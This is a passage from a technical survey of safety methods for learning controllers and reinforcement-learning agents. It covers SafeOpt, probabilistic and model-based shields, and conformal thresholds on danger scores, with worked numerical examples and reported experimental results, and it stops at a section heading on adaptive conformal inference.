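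SafeOpt and LoSBO search a grid of candidate settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. A variant of LoSBO avoids the grid and has been tested with up to ten parameters. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) ran SafeOpt on a problem with 1,000 parameters, and it never expanded beyond its starting points. Their own method requires only a minimum probability of safety at each step, rather than safety throughout the run.

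### The record on real machines

The heuristic versions have worked in practice. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned the controllers of small drones this way, with β = 2, and other teams have tuned robot arms and four-legged robots. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge these successes. Some of their test functions were also fairly bumpy, which makes it harder for the intervals to contain them, whereas a well-designed controller may respond more smoothly to its settings.

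But smoothness is least likely near the boundary between stable and unstable behavior, where it matters most. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose deviation from its target is multiplied by a constant at every step. With a constant of 0.9999 the deviation slowly dies out, and with 1.0001 it grows exponentially. Such a change is hard to predict from measurements well inside the stable range.

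The successes are also compatible with the failure rate that Fiedler and colleagues measured. If 3.95% of runs contain a violation, there is a 45% chance that 20 independent runs contain none. If the engineers found a working β through earlier trials, any failures in those trials should also be counted.

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used their own SafeOpt-type method to tune six controller gains on a real electric motor. They recorded 39 threshold violations in five runs of 100 trials. Most occurred in the early phase, when the method deliberately tests the edge of the safe set. Most meant only that the motor responded more slowly or overshot more than desired, and the current never exceeded the limit that protects the hardware.

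Fiedler and colleagues conclude that heuristic versions behave cautiously but do not enforce a hard limit, which fits the motor results. Such caution may be enough if a violation means a sluggish motor and a person can stop the trial. Wang and colleagues advise against relying on such a method alone for a drone that could crash. For safety-critical machines in general, they recommend adding physical interlocks, emergency shutdown conditions or a separate safety filter based on a model of the system.

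## Shields computed from a model that is still being estimated

A shield relies on a model of the environment, usually a Markov decision process, whereas SafeOpt relies on a limit on how abruptly the safety margin can change between settings. The model lists every state the system can be in, every action available there, and the probability of each possible next state. A program uses the model to work out which actions to allow in each state, so a shield can be ready before the agent's first move. But if the probabilities are wrong, the list of permitted actions may be wrong too, and some recent shields use probabilities that the agent is still estimating.

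### From a model to a list of permitted actions

Like the perfect filter described earlier, a classical shield rules out failure altogether by allowing only actions that are certain to lead to another recoverable state. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out that such a shield may block most actions, because even a tiny chance of failure counts. Suppose the cleaning robot's floor is divided into tiles, and on every tile the robot may slip to any neighbouring one. A long enough series of slips can then take the robot from any tile to the stairs, so no action meets the classical standard.

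Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues introduced a shield that tolerates some risk in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). They computed the danger of each decision from the safety-relevant part of a known model. In Pac-Man and a service-robot task, the shielded agents needed far fewer episodes to learn.

The version discussed here looks h steps ahead. The probability of staying safe for h steps after taking action a in state s is

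Pₕ(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · max over a′ of Pₕ₋₁(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, T is the probability of reaching each one, and failed states contribute zero. The shield allows the action if the sum is at least 1 − θ, where θ is the tolerated risk. Taking the maximum assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards.

Suppose a move along the edge of the stairs has a 3% chance of making the robot fall, and the robot can always turn away safely if it doesn't fall. The robot then has a 97% chance of staying safe, so a shield with θ = 5% allows the move. As with SQRL's gate, small risks can add up. If the robot makes 20 such moves in a row, it has a 46% chance of falling.

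Sometimes no action is safe enough. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, set the threshold relative to the best available action, so at least one action always passes. They warn that a shield with a short horizon can let the agent reach states where every action is very risky. In such a state, a relative threshold still permits an action that may be dangerous.

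### What a shield can promise when the model is right

Heck and colleagues prove that a classical shield can guarantee safety without interfering with any safe policy. They also prove that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can do both, even with a perfect model.

Suppose a coin toss sends the robot into the left or right corridor, and each corridor offers one harmless action and one that always causes a fall. The risk limit is 50%. Under a policy that chooses the harmful action in only one corridor, the robot falls half the time, which is within the limit. Under a policy that chooses it in both, the robot always falls. When the robot proposes the harmful action on the left, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done on the right. Blocking the action may interfere with a policy that is within the limit, but allowing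 harmful actions in both corridors may let the robot fall every time.

A shield computed from the best case for the corridor the robot did not enter would allow both reckless actions, while one computed from the worst case would allow neither. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, a worst-case shield permitted the same actions as a classical one, so they also build shields that start with only the safest actions and add others after each episode, as long as the overall risk stays within the limit.

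If the program makes these additions during an episode, the shield can fail even when its model is exact. The program may allow the reckless action on the left when the robot goes left, and the one on the right when it goes right. Each updated shield is safe by itself, but the robot always falls under the resulting policy.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) avoid the dilemma by giving the agent a risk budget. Before each move, the agent must state how it would divide the remaining budget among the possible next states. In the corridor example, it must commit to being reckless on one side before the coin lands. A robot with a budget of 10% can make three of the 3% moves along the stairs, after which 1.4% remains and the shield blocks a fourth. Three moves carry a total risk of 8.7%, and four would carry 11.5%.

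These guarantees hold only while the shield stays on. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of the game Snake. In most experiments, the policies learned with a shield ended up less safe than those learned without one. An agent that never takes a dangerous action doesn't experience the penalty for it. Penalizing the agent for every blocked action didn't solve the problem.

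### Three ways to estimate a probability

A program that computes a probabilistic shield for an unfamiliar environment has to estimate the transition probabilities from recorded visits. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) compare three estimators, all of which assume that the designers know which transitions are possible.

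The simplest method gives a single number. It adds the same number of imaginary observations to the count for each possible next state, then uses each state's share of the total as its estimated probability. With the paper's settings and two possible next states, the estimated chance of a slip after k slips in n visits is (k + 9)/(n + 18), which is 50% before any visits.

A PAC interval ("probably approximately correct") instead gives a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, it extends on each side of the observed share by

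√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

where δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value. With δ = 0.001, 100 visits give a half-width of 0.195, or almost 20 percentage points. Narrowing it to 0.02 takes about 9,500 visits to that one action in that one state. The formula is wasteful for rare events: after 100 visits without a slip, the calculation for clean trials limits the risk to about 7% at similar confidence.

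*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses these intervals to compute a shield from a fixed log. The method divides the accepted probability of error among all uncertain transitions. If a 10% chance of error is accepted for the whole model and it has 100 uncertain transitions, each gets δ = 0.001. There is then at least 90% confidence that all the intervals are correct, and the shield assumes the worst transition probabilities they allow.

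The third option, linearly updated intervals, starts from a wide range and moves towards the observed share as data arrive. The program treats the starting range as worth a certain number of visits, and uses a smaller number when the data contradict the current range. In the experiments, these numbers are 10 and 5. The table shows all three estimators for an action that slips on 2% of visits, with a starting range of almost 0 to 1 for the linear updates and δ = 0.001 for the PAC intervals.

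| Visits | Slips | Point estimate | PAC interval | Linearly updated interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 9.3% | 0–21.5% | 1.8–10.9% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.8% | 0–8.2% | 2.0–3.0% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.1% | 0.1–3.9% | 2.0–2.1% |

If the shield uses the worst-case end of each interval and θ is 5%, it allows the action after about 320 visits with linear updates and about 4,200 with PAC intervals. The point estimate drops below 5% after about 270 visits.

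Only the PAC intervals come with a guarantee for finite data. A linearly updated interval narrows in proportion to 1/n, faster than the random error in the observed share, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. After 10,000 visits, the interval in the table is 0.1 percentage points wide, but the observed share typically differs from the true probability by 0.14 points. A shield that uses the worst-case probability in such an interval can therefore still underestimate the danger.

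Small uncertainties also add up over the horizon. Suppose the only way forward crosses ten tiles, each with a true risk of 0.1%, so the crossing has a 1% risk. If the upper end of each tile's risk interval is two percentage points above the true risk, the worst-case risk for the crossing is 19%, and the shield blocks it. Because of this effect, a cautious shield needs more data when the horizon is longer.

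### A shield that changes while the agent learns

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate their intervals from existing data or a simulator before the agent starts, so their guarantee covers training as well as later use. The shield becomes less restrictive as the sample grows. They also show that a shield built on point estimates can violate the safety requirement. Brorholt and colleagues object that this approach ignores safety during the initial data collection.

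Their own method estimates the model, updates the shield and trains the policy in a single loop. The agent starts with no data. The program records the agent's steps in a table of counts and recomputes the probabilities and the shield after every 1,000 episodes. By default, the shield uses linearly updated intervals, assumes the worst case within them (the "robust" setting), looks 100 steps ahead and allows a risk of up to 5%. If no action meets that limit, the fallback allows every action whose estimated safety is within one percentage point of the best.

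During the 1,000 episodes before the first update, the robust shield relied on this fallback most of the time because every action looked unsafe. The fallback may offer little protection in that situation. An extremely pessimistic model can put the worst-case chance of staying safe close to zero for every action. All actions are then within one point of the best, so the fallback allows them all, which has the same effect as having no shield.

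The researchers tested the method in five simulated environments:

- In the aircraft task, a plane has to keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random.
- In the antlion task, an ant has to get around a predator and may slip towards it.
- In the sinkholes task, the agent tries to reach one of several goals without falling into a hole.
- In the crossroads task, it chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, and then follows that road for 100 steps.
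- In the gravity task, it visits checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it.

The experiments covered 21 configurations, each run 100 times. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. Agents without a shield were generally less safe, despite a large penalty for violations. In the gravity task, the final policy without a shield failed in 99.2% of episodes, compared with about 4% with the default adaptive shield.

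The table shows how often the final policy produced an unsafe episode when the default shield looked ahead by different numbers of steps.

| Environment | 6 steps | 75 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 8.2% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 3.1% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Sinkholes | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 40.1% | 40.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gravity | 47.1% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 1.5% |

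In the crossroads task, the agent took the dangerous road whether the shield looked 6 or 75 steps ahead. The only decision that matters comes at the start, and even 75 steps was too short to detect the danger from there. More data would not have helped, because a shield with perfect probabilities and the same horizon would make the same mistake. In the gravity task, a longer horizon improved safety, but average reward fell from 24.6 with 6 steps to 1.2 with 200.

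The aircraft results exceed the 5% threshold at every horizon. The other plane moves at random, so the agent needs more data to learn its behaviour, and the shield kept relying on its fallback. Here the robust reading didn't make the policy safer than an optimistic one, which assumes the best probabilities within each interval. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds an imperfect route and flies it often, which narrows the intervals along it. Because the robust shield penalises a lack of data, that route then looks safer than routes the agent has rarely tried, and the shield keeps the agent on it even if a safer one exists.

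The shield with point estimates had a different problem. In a recorded run of the antlion task, its agent almost never left the area around the start. The paper doesn't explain why, but the fallback may be responsible. When the shield initially assumes that every possible outcome is equally likely, slips look common everywhere, but moves away from the predator still look safer than moves towards it. The fallback would then permit only moves away from the predator. With worst-case intervals, all moves can look equally risky, so the agent can explore.

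More frequent updates did not reliably help either. With an update every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the share of unsafe episodes rose from 7.0% to 12.9% in the aircraft task and from 4.0% to 9.7% in the antlion task. In the gravity task it fell from 8.2% to zero, but the average reward dropped from 12.9 to −2.3. An early update may commit the agent to whatever route it tried first. Each update also changes the environment the policy learns in, and in three of the tasks performance temporarily worsened after updates.

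Repeated updates also raise a statistical problem for PAC intervals. The experiments accept a 10% chance of error for each estimated model. A run of 10,000 episodes computes nine models from data, so if the error probabilities add up, the chance that at least one model is wrong could be as high as 90%. Dividing the 10% among the updates would solve this with fairly few extra visits, because the required number of visits grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Going from δ = 0.001 to 0.0001 takes about 30% more visits.

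### Known to be risky, or not yet known

A robust shield uses only the worst end of each interval, which combines how dangerous the action has been with how little the agent knows about it. Suppose the robot has tried one action 10,000 times and slipped on 18% of them, and has tried a second action 100 times without slipping. With δ = 0.001, the worst case is about a 20% chance of slipping for both actions, and the shield blocks both, although the evidence is strong only against the first and the second may be perfectly safe.

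Under the optimistic reading, the estimated risk is about 16% for the first action and zero for the second, so a 5% threshold allows only the second. But this reading also allows truly dangerous actions until there is enough data to rule them out. With the same PAC intervals, ruling out an action that slips on 20% of visits would take about 170 visits and 34 accidents.

Brorholt and colleagues keep the robust reading but let the agent take a random action on 5% of its steps, chosen from all actions, including blocked ones. Otherwise, the intervals for blocked actions could stay wide permanently because of censored feedback. When the researchers allowed only permitted random actions, the agent eventually stopped exploring after the shield had found an acceptable route. This kept the agent from finding better routes in the antlion and gravity tasks. In some other tasks, the first route was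 good enough that the restriction made no significant difference to the reward.

The exception makes exploration less safe. If the robot spends 20 steps beside the stairs and one of its four actions leads over the edge, random exploration has a 1.25% chance of selecting that action at each step and a 22% chance of selecting it at least once over the 20 steps. No statistical guarantee for the shield applies to these steps. The comparison of the two exploration rules covers the final policies, so it does not measure how many accidents the exploration itself caused.

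Random exploration also collects evidence slowly. If the robot tries a blocked action on 1.25% of its visits to a tile, it needs around 340,000 visits to get the 4,200 trials that the PAC shield required in the earlier example. Brorholt and colleagues suggest directing exploration towards rarely tried states and actions. They also suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it later, which would give the agent data sooner but allow more risk at first.

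### Looking ahead in a learned world model

A table of counts is impractical if the agent sees through a camera, because almost every image is new. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) instead uses a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what the agent will observe next. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 possible futures for 15 steps each and uses a safety critic to estimate the danger up to step 30. The action passes if at least 99% of the simulated futures are safe. Otherwise, a learned backup policy takes over.

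The method needs people to label which states are unsafe, but not to list the states or transitions in advance. Its guarantee requires the model to be accurate in every state. With the paper's settings, the predicted distribution over next states may differ from the true one by at most 0.003, measured as the largest error in the probability of any event. If the model were a table of counts with four possible next states, the paper's formula would require trying each action in each state more than ten million times to reach this accuracy with 99% confidence. Each agent in the experiments had ten million steps in total. The formula probably greatly overestimates the number of trials needed, and a neural network can generalise between similar states, but the experiments do not come close to meeting the conditions of the proof.

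In five Atari games, the shield reduced violations during training compared with the same agent without it. In *Kung Fu Master*, violations fell from 427,476 to 10,936, but in the racing game *Enduro* they fell only from 167,933 to 132,147. Rainbow, an older algorithm without a shield, had fewer violations in *Enduro*, at 108,000. These numbers come from one training run per method and game, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training, because the agent has to learn every component from scratch.

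In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, a follow-up on simulated robots, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) state that the agent stays safe after an override only if the backup policy has converged. They also found that results varied widely between runs, and suspect this was because the task policy kept driving towards the danger while the backup policy kept braking. Training the task policy with a penalty for danger made learning more stable.

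*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a later version, which starts with a backup controller designed in advance and a region where that controller is known to keep the system safe. The shield lets the learned policy act only if the model predicts, with high confidence, that the backup controller could still return the system to this region. The shielded agents had some violations early in training, because the model's confidence intervals were not yet reliable, but by the end of training they had none in any of the ten tasks. On a hopping robot, the shield overrode the learned policy at every step, so the safety record for that task shows only how safe the backup controller is.

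### Shields that have to witness failures first

Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, assume even less prior knowledge than Brorholt and colleagues, because the agent doesn't know which transitions are possible. Their program builds the model's states from recorded runs. It arranges the runs in a tree that branches wherever they diverge, then merges points whose later observations are statistically similar. The result is an automaton, a compact model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety.

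The first shield allows every action, since there is no model yet. During training, the program treats an action with unknown effects as leaving the agent as safe as before. For the final shield, it treats such an action as a failure. According to the paper, using this cautious assumption from the start would prevent exploration. With the permissive assumption, the agent has to experience some violations before the shield can prevent similar ones, and the method gives no guarantee for a finite amount of data.

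The program describes each tile only by its terrain and by which neighbouring tiles contain a pit. The agent can therefore learn from a fall on one tile about the risk of similar tiles, which it could not do if it kept a separate count for every tile. This works only if the description includes everything relevant to safety. If two tiles have the same description but one is more slippery, the model may treat them as equally risky.

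Tappler and colleagues tested the method in 24 gridworlds of three types, with 30 runs of 30,000 episodes each. The shield looked only two steps ahead. In the smallest worlds with pits along a zigzag path, it made almost no difference. In a larger world of this type, agents with and without a shield consistently fell into pits at first. Shielded agents began reaching the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents needed about twice as long. In the largest world with walls, all 30 shielded agents consistently reached the goal after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents still did not do so reliably after 30,000. In the third type, where slippery shortcuts ran near the pits, the shield did not noticeably change the rewards or the number of violations, probably because the agents found safe paths without it.

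## Conformal thresholds on a fixed danger score

A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model, but split conformal calibration works even with an inaccurate danger score. It uses recorded hazards (dangerous actions with known outcomes) to set a threshold on the score, which limits the rate of missed hazards even when only a few dozen have been recorded. However, the score must stay fixed, and new hazards must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A system that is still learning tends to violate both conditions.

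### Setting the threshold by counting

Suppose the engineers have trained a danger score for the cleaning robot and want the gate to accept at most a fraction δ of dangerous actions, say 2%. They collect a calibration set of n dangerous actions not used in training. They score each one, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and compute k = δ(n + 1), rounded down. The k-th lowest score becomes the threshold, and the gate refuses every action that scores at or above it.

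With 99 hazards, k is 2. If the three lowest scores are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.19, the threshold is 0.11.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. Suppose we add a new hazard to the 99 old ones and sort all 100 scores. If the hazards are exchangeable, meaning every order of drawing them was equally likely, the new one has the same chance of landing in each of the 100 positions. The gate accepts it only if its score is one of the two lowest, so the probability of a miss is at most 2%. In general, this probability is at most k/(n + 1), which never exceeds δ.

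Since k must be at least 1, the method needs at least 1/δ − 1 hazards, which is 49 for a δ of 2% and 99 for 1%. With fewer, the rule gives no threshold and the gate must refuse every action. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) show in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that other rules based on the order of the scores can do little better. With 24 hazards and a δ of 2%, any such rule raises false alarms on at least half of the safe actions. They recommend collecting about one and a half times the minimum number of hazards.

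The calculation doesn't use safe actions, so it doesn't matter how rare hazards are in normal use. Engineers can stage them, as long as the staged hazards resemble real ones.

### What a bad score costs

The proof does not depend on the quality of the score. Luo and colleagues tested this on a warning system for a robot that picks up objects, using a network's estimate of whether each grasp would succeed as the score. With an allowed miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of the failing grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of the good ones. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. Random numbers have the same distribution for safe and dangerous actions, so a threshold that stops 95% of dangerous actions also stops about 95% of safe ones.

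A score that has not converged therefore makes a calibrated gate overcautious, which is the less dangerous error.

Conformal calibration needs less data than the formula for clean trials because its guarantee is weaker. The formula requires 149 trials to support a failure rate of 2% at 95% confidence, about three times the 49 hazards here. The conformal 2% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) point out in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* that the rate for one particular set follows a beta distribution around this average. With 49 hazards, there is a 37% chance that the gate's true miss rate is above 2%, and an 8% chance that it is above 5%. More hazards narrow the spread, so the chance of a miss rate above 3% falls from 22% with 49 hazards to about 3% with 598.

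The limit also applies to each hazard separately, so the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of hazards. If the hazards are related, the misses may cluster. Luo and colleagues consider this a minor worry for a single driver, who will rarely face two collisions, but a more serious one for a company with a large fleet.

### How learning breaks the guarantee

If the engineers set the threshold at 0.11 and then train the network for another night, the new network may give lower scores to everything, and the old threshold would then let more hazards through. If the extra training did not use the calibration hazards, the engineers can score them again and compute a new threshold. If the training did use them, the network may have memorised them. All 99 might then score close to 1, which would put the new threshold close to 1 and let through a new hazard with a score of 0.6.

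Setting hazards aside for calibration is a serious drawback when there are only a few. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) avoids this with a nearest-neighbour warning system that uses all 25 recorded unsafe trajectories both to classify situations and to calibrate, and still keeps its error guarantee. The conventional classifiers it was compared with kept 10 of the 25 for calibration. By the counting argument, the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed is about 9% with 10 hazards and about 4% with 25.

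A change of policy is harder to deal with, because the hazards were recorded under the old policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car that plans its path around a pedestrian. The car keeps clear of a zone around the pedestrian's predicted path, and calibration sets the zone's radius so that the pedestrian should stay inside it 90% of the time. But the pedestrian reacts to the car, so a new radius changes the car's path, which changes the pedestrian's path and therefore the radius the car needs.

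When the researchers kept an old radius, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed inside the zone fell to almost zero. Recalibrating after every policy update did not prevent this in the early rounds, because each new policy ran with a radius calibrated for the one before it. Adding a margin proportional to the change in the policy kept the share at its target throughout. In a second test, with drones, even the methods without this margin avoided collisions, probably because the other drones had also learned to avoid them and hardly changed their behaviour.

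The margin requires a known limit on how strongly the pedestrian can react, much as SafeOpt needs a limit on how abruptly a function can change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) relies on a similar limit for controllers built on barrier functions.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) reweights the old data instead. If a safe policy drove along the stairs on 2% of its moves and a new policy would do so on 20%, each old record of that move counts ten times. The agent can compute these weights because it knows how often each policy would choose each action, even if it doesn't know what would happen next. But for moves that the safe policy almost never made, the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted records. The method therefore caps the ratio between the two policies' probabilities of choosing an action, and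 raises the cap step by step until the estimated risk, plus an allowance for the unseen case, reaches the limit. Picking the boldest policy that looks safe would bring back the winner's curse. The method extends conformal risk control, which limits an average loss and which other researchers apply to the tool calls of language-model agents.

Without such a correction, the guarantee weakens by the size of the shift. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the prediction errors of a cruise-control filter, and the same reasoning applies to hazards. If the shift changes the probability of every event by at most five percentage points, a 2% limit on misses becomes 7%. Engineers need to know the size of the shift to use this result, and Zhou and colleagues did not estimate it. Other methods move the threshold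 as errors occur, but their guarantee covers only the long-run average error rate.

Using several steps from the same trajectory also violates the assumptions, because the steps resemble one another. If 49 hazards consist of seven nearly identical moments from each of seven falls, they carry little more information than seven hazards, and seven hazards cannot support a miss rate below 12.5%. Luo and colleagues therefore took one trajectory from each recorded driving scene.

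### A maze with a movable block

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, held the conformal level constant and varied the information available to the gate. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with one block, placed at random in each episode. Each action consists of five pushes, and if the gate rejects it, the ball brakes. An action is hazardous if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows.

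The planner uses a world model. Its encoder compresses two camera images and the ball's position and velocity into a list of numbers, the latent. The block appears only in the images, and the encoder may drop it, since its training rewards predicting the next latent and not avoiding collisions. A gate that reads only this latent then gives the same score to a push into the block and to the same push when the way is clear. The researchers compared three designs, which differ in where the safety labels enter:

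- In the first design, the world model learns without labels, and a classifier on top of the planner's latent supplies the danger score.
- In the second, the world model also learns to predict the labels, so the planner and the gate share a jointly trained latent.
- In the third, a separate encoder learns from the labels alone and produces a safety latent for the gate, while the planner keeps the original world model.

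To compare the latents, the researchers sorted the recorded transitions into cells, using 100 groups of similar latents and nine of similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose one cell holds 60 safe transitions and no hazards, a second holds 30 safe transitions and one hazard, and a third holds 10 safe transitions and 20 hazards. The overlap is 40%, and most of it comes from the second cell, which has only one hazard.

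The overlap is the lowest possible false alarm rate for a gate that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards. Such a gate must refuse every cell that contains a recorded hazard, along with all the safe transitions in that cell. It reaches the minimum if it refuses no other cells.

However, the overlap depends on the size of the cells. Grouping the latents into 200 cells instead of 100 lowered it from about 97% to 85% for the planner's latent and from 45% to 37% for the safety latent. With fine enough cells, it would drop to zero for any encoder, because each transition would have its own cell. The overlap is therefore useful for ranking encoders at the same resolution, but it is not a limit on the gates the researchers ran, because those used a trained classifier, which can separate safe actions from hazards within a cell.

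For calibration, the researchers took one hazard from each of 598 episodes and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score, which corresponds to a δ of 2%. The last row of the table shows how many of the reachable goals the planner reached with each gate.

| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
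| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

All three gates accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as the theorem predicts. But the gate on the planner's latent accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, compared with 2.9% for the gate on the safety latent. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the average over all hazards. If, for example, a tenth of the hazards involve the block, a gate that accepts 15.3% of those and 0.3% of the others accepts 1.8% overall.

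The researchers confirmed that the planner's latent had lost information about the block's position by testing 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in where the block was, which made the same action safe in one and hazardous in the other. The gate on the planner's latent never told the two scenes apart, refusing the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepting it in both scenes of the other 116. The gate on the safety latent told them apart in 86% of pairs. Adding the labels to the world model's training raised the planner gate's rate to only 10%.

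Engineers who know about such a subgroup can protect it by computing one threshold from block hazards and another from wall hazards, then using the lower of the two. This limits the miss rate in both groups, but it takes at least 49 hazards of each kind for a δ of 2%, and a gate that cannot detect the block will raise many more false alarms. It doesn't help with subgroups that nobody has thought of.

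The false alarm rates depend on the classifier as well as on the latent. The same small classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when it received the exact positions of the ball and the block, more than it refused with the safety latent. Those positions contain the relevant information, but the classifier may have trouble using it.

### From random pushes to a planner

The 598 calibration hazards came from random pushes, but in use the gate screens actions that the planner proposes. The 2% limit therefore doesn't cover runs with the planner, an extension Mootz and colleagues leave to future work. The difference could matter a good deal for a gate that has lost the block. In the example above, if half of the planner's hazards involved the block instead of a tenth, the same threshold would miss almost 8% of all hazards, up from 1.8%.

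Without a gate, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% with the block. With the gate on the safety latent, it reached as many goals, and the contact rates fell to 6% and 1%. With the gate on the planner's latent, they were 1% and 3%. That gate looks safe partly because, in 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal, the ball had reached neither the goal nor an obstacle after 60 actions.

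The comparison is not quite even, because the safety latent's gate used a different classifier in these runs, one trained together with its encoder. The researchers also ran only 150 episodes per gate and trained the world model once for each of the other two designs. Still, the gap between 72% of goals and 39% or less is too large to be explained by the choice of episodes.

### Hazards that the sensors cannot show

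In the maze, the images showed the block, but the encoder did not preserve that information. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied hazards that the camera cannot see at all. A robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the gate had to prevent spills. They compared a world model that used only a camera with one that also used a touch sensor in the gripper. Before calibration, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill.

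The researchers calibrated both gates on 50 recorded spills with an allowed miss rate of 12%. The camera-only gate had to refuse any sequence with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the gate with touch refused only those at 24% or more. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each gate let 14% of the pours through, which is consistent with the 12% limit. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the gate with touch allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only gate 18%. Because the camera-only gate lacked touch data, calibration limited its misses by making it refuse more harmless pours, as happened with the random scores.

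But calibrating the threshold does not help if the fallback action is wrong. In another task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. A filter trained only on colour images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. Its learned safe policy left the pan where it was, so a stricter threshold would only have triggered the wrong action sooner. The researchers then trained a world model that still received only colour images but also had to predict infrared ones. The new filter lifted the pan every time, although often earlier than necessary. The corresponding theorem for the maze assumes that braking always keeps the ball safe, which was easy to ensure there.

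### When the threshold changes the situations it meets

Zhou and colleagues note that putting a calibrated threshold into a filter changes the episodes that follow, so a guarantee for whole episodes requires recalibrating with the new filter in place.

Tabbara and colleagues encountered this problem with five reachability filters for a simulated car that overtakes another. Each filter has a learned safety value and a learned safe policy. They took one state from each of 10,000 trajectories, ran the safe policy from there, and measured how much the learned value had overestimated the result. They then set a correction that the overestimate should exceed in only a small share α of states. The gate subtracts this correction from the predicted value and switches to the safe policy if the difference is zero or less.

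A smaller α means a larger correction and an earlier handover, but it did not consistently reduce violations in batches of 50 trials. At an α of 6%, the filter with the largest correction had violations in 22% of trials, compared with 2% to 8% for the other four and 46% without a filter. Chance may explain some of this, but the researchers also suspect that the early handovers put the safe policy into states that were rare in its training. They acknowledge, too, that the calibration trajectories came from a gate with a different switching rule.

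They also combined the five filters. The ordinary controller continues if at least one corrected value is positive, and otherwise the car follows the safe policy of the filter with the highest value. This ensemble had violations in 4% of trials, better than the average filter and close to the best one. Its statistical guarantee is weaker, because picking the highest of five values favours overestimates (the winner's curse). Each filter's correction may be too small for 6% of states, so the highest corrected value could be an overestimate for up to 30% of them.

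The method therefore has a second stage, in which the researchers freeze the whole system, run it from new starting points and count the trajectories with a violation, so the data come from the gate they intend to use. This takes more trials than calibrating a threshold. If the ensemble's 50 trials served as the test, its two violations would give an upper bound of about 12% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Any later change to the score, the threshold or the controller would require a new set of trials.

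## Thresholds that move with observed errors

A conformal threshold on a fixed danger score is valid only while new hazards resemble the recorded ones. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) doesn't need that condition. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced it for forecasts whose outcomes soon become known, such as a stock's volatility on the next trading day. ACI widens its margin after each error and narrows it slightly after each success, so its long-run error rate approaches a chosen level no matter how the environment changes. Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi) later applied this rule to a learned safety filter.

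### How the margin adapts

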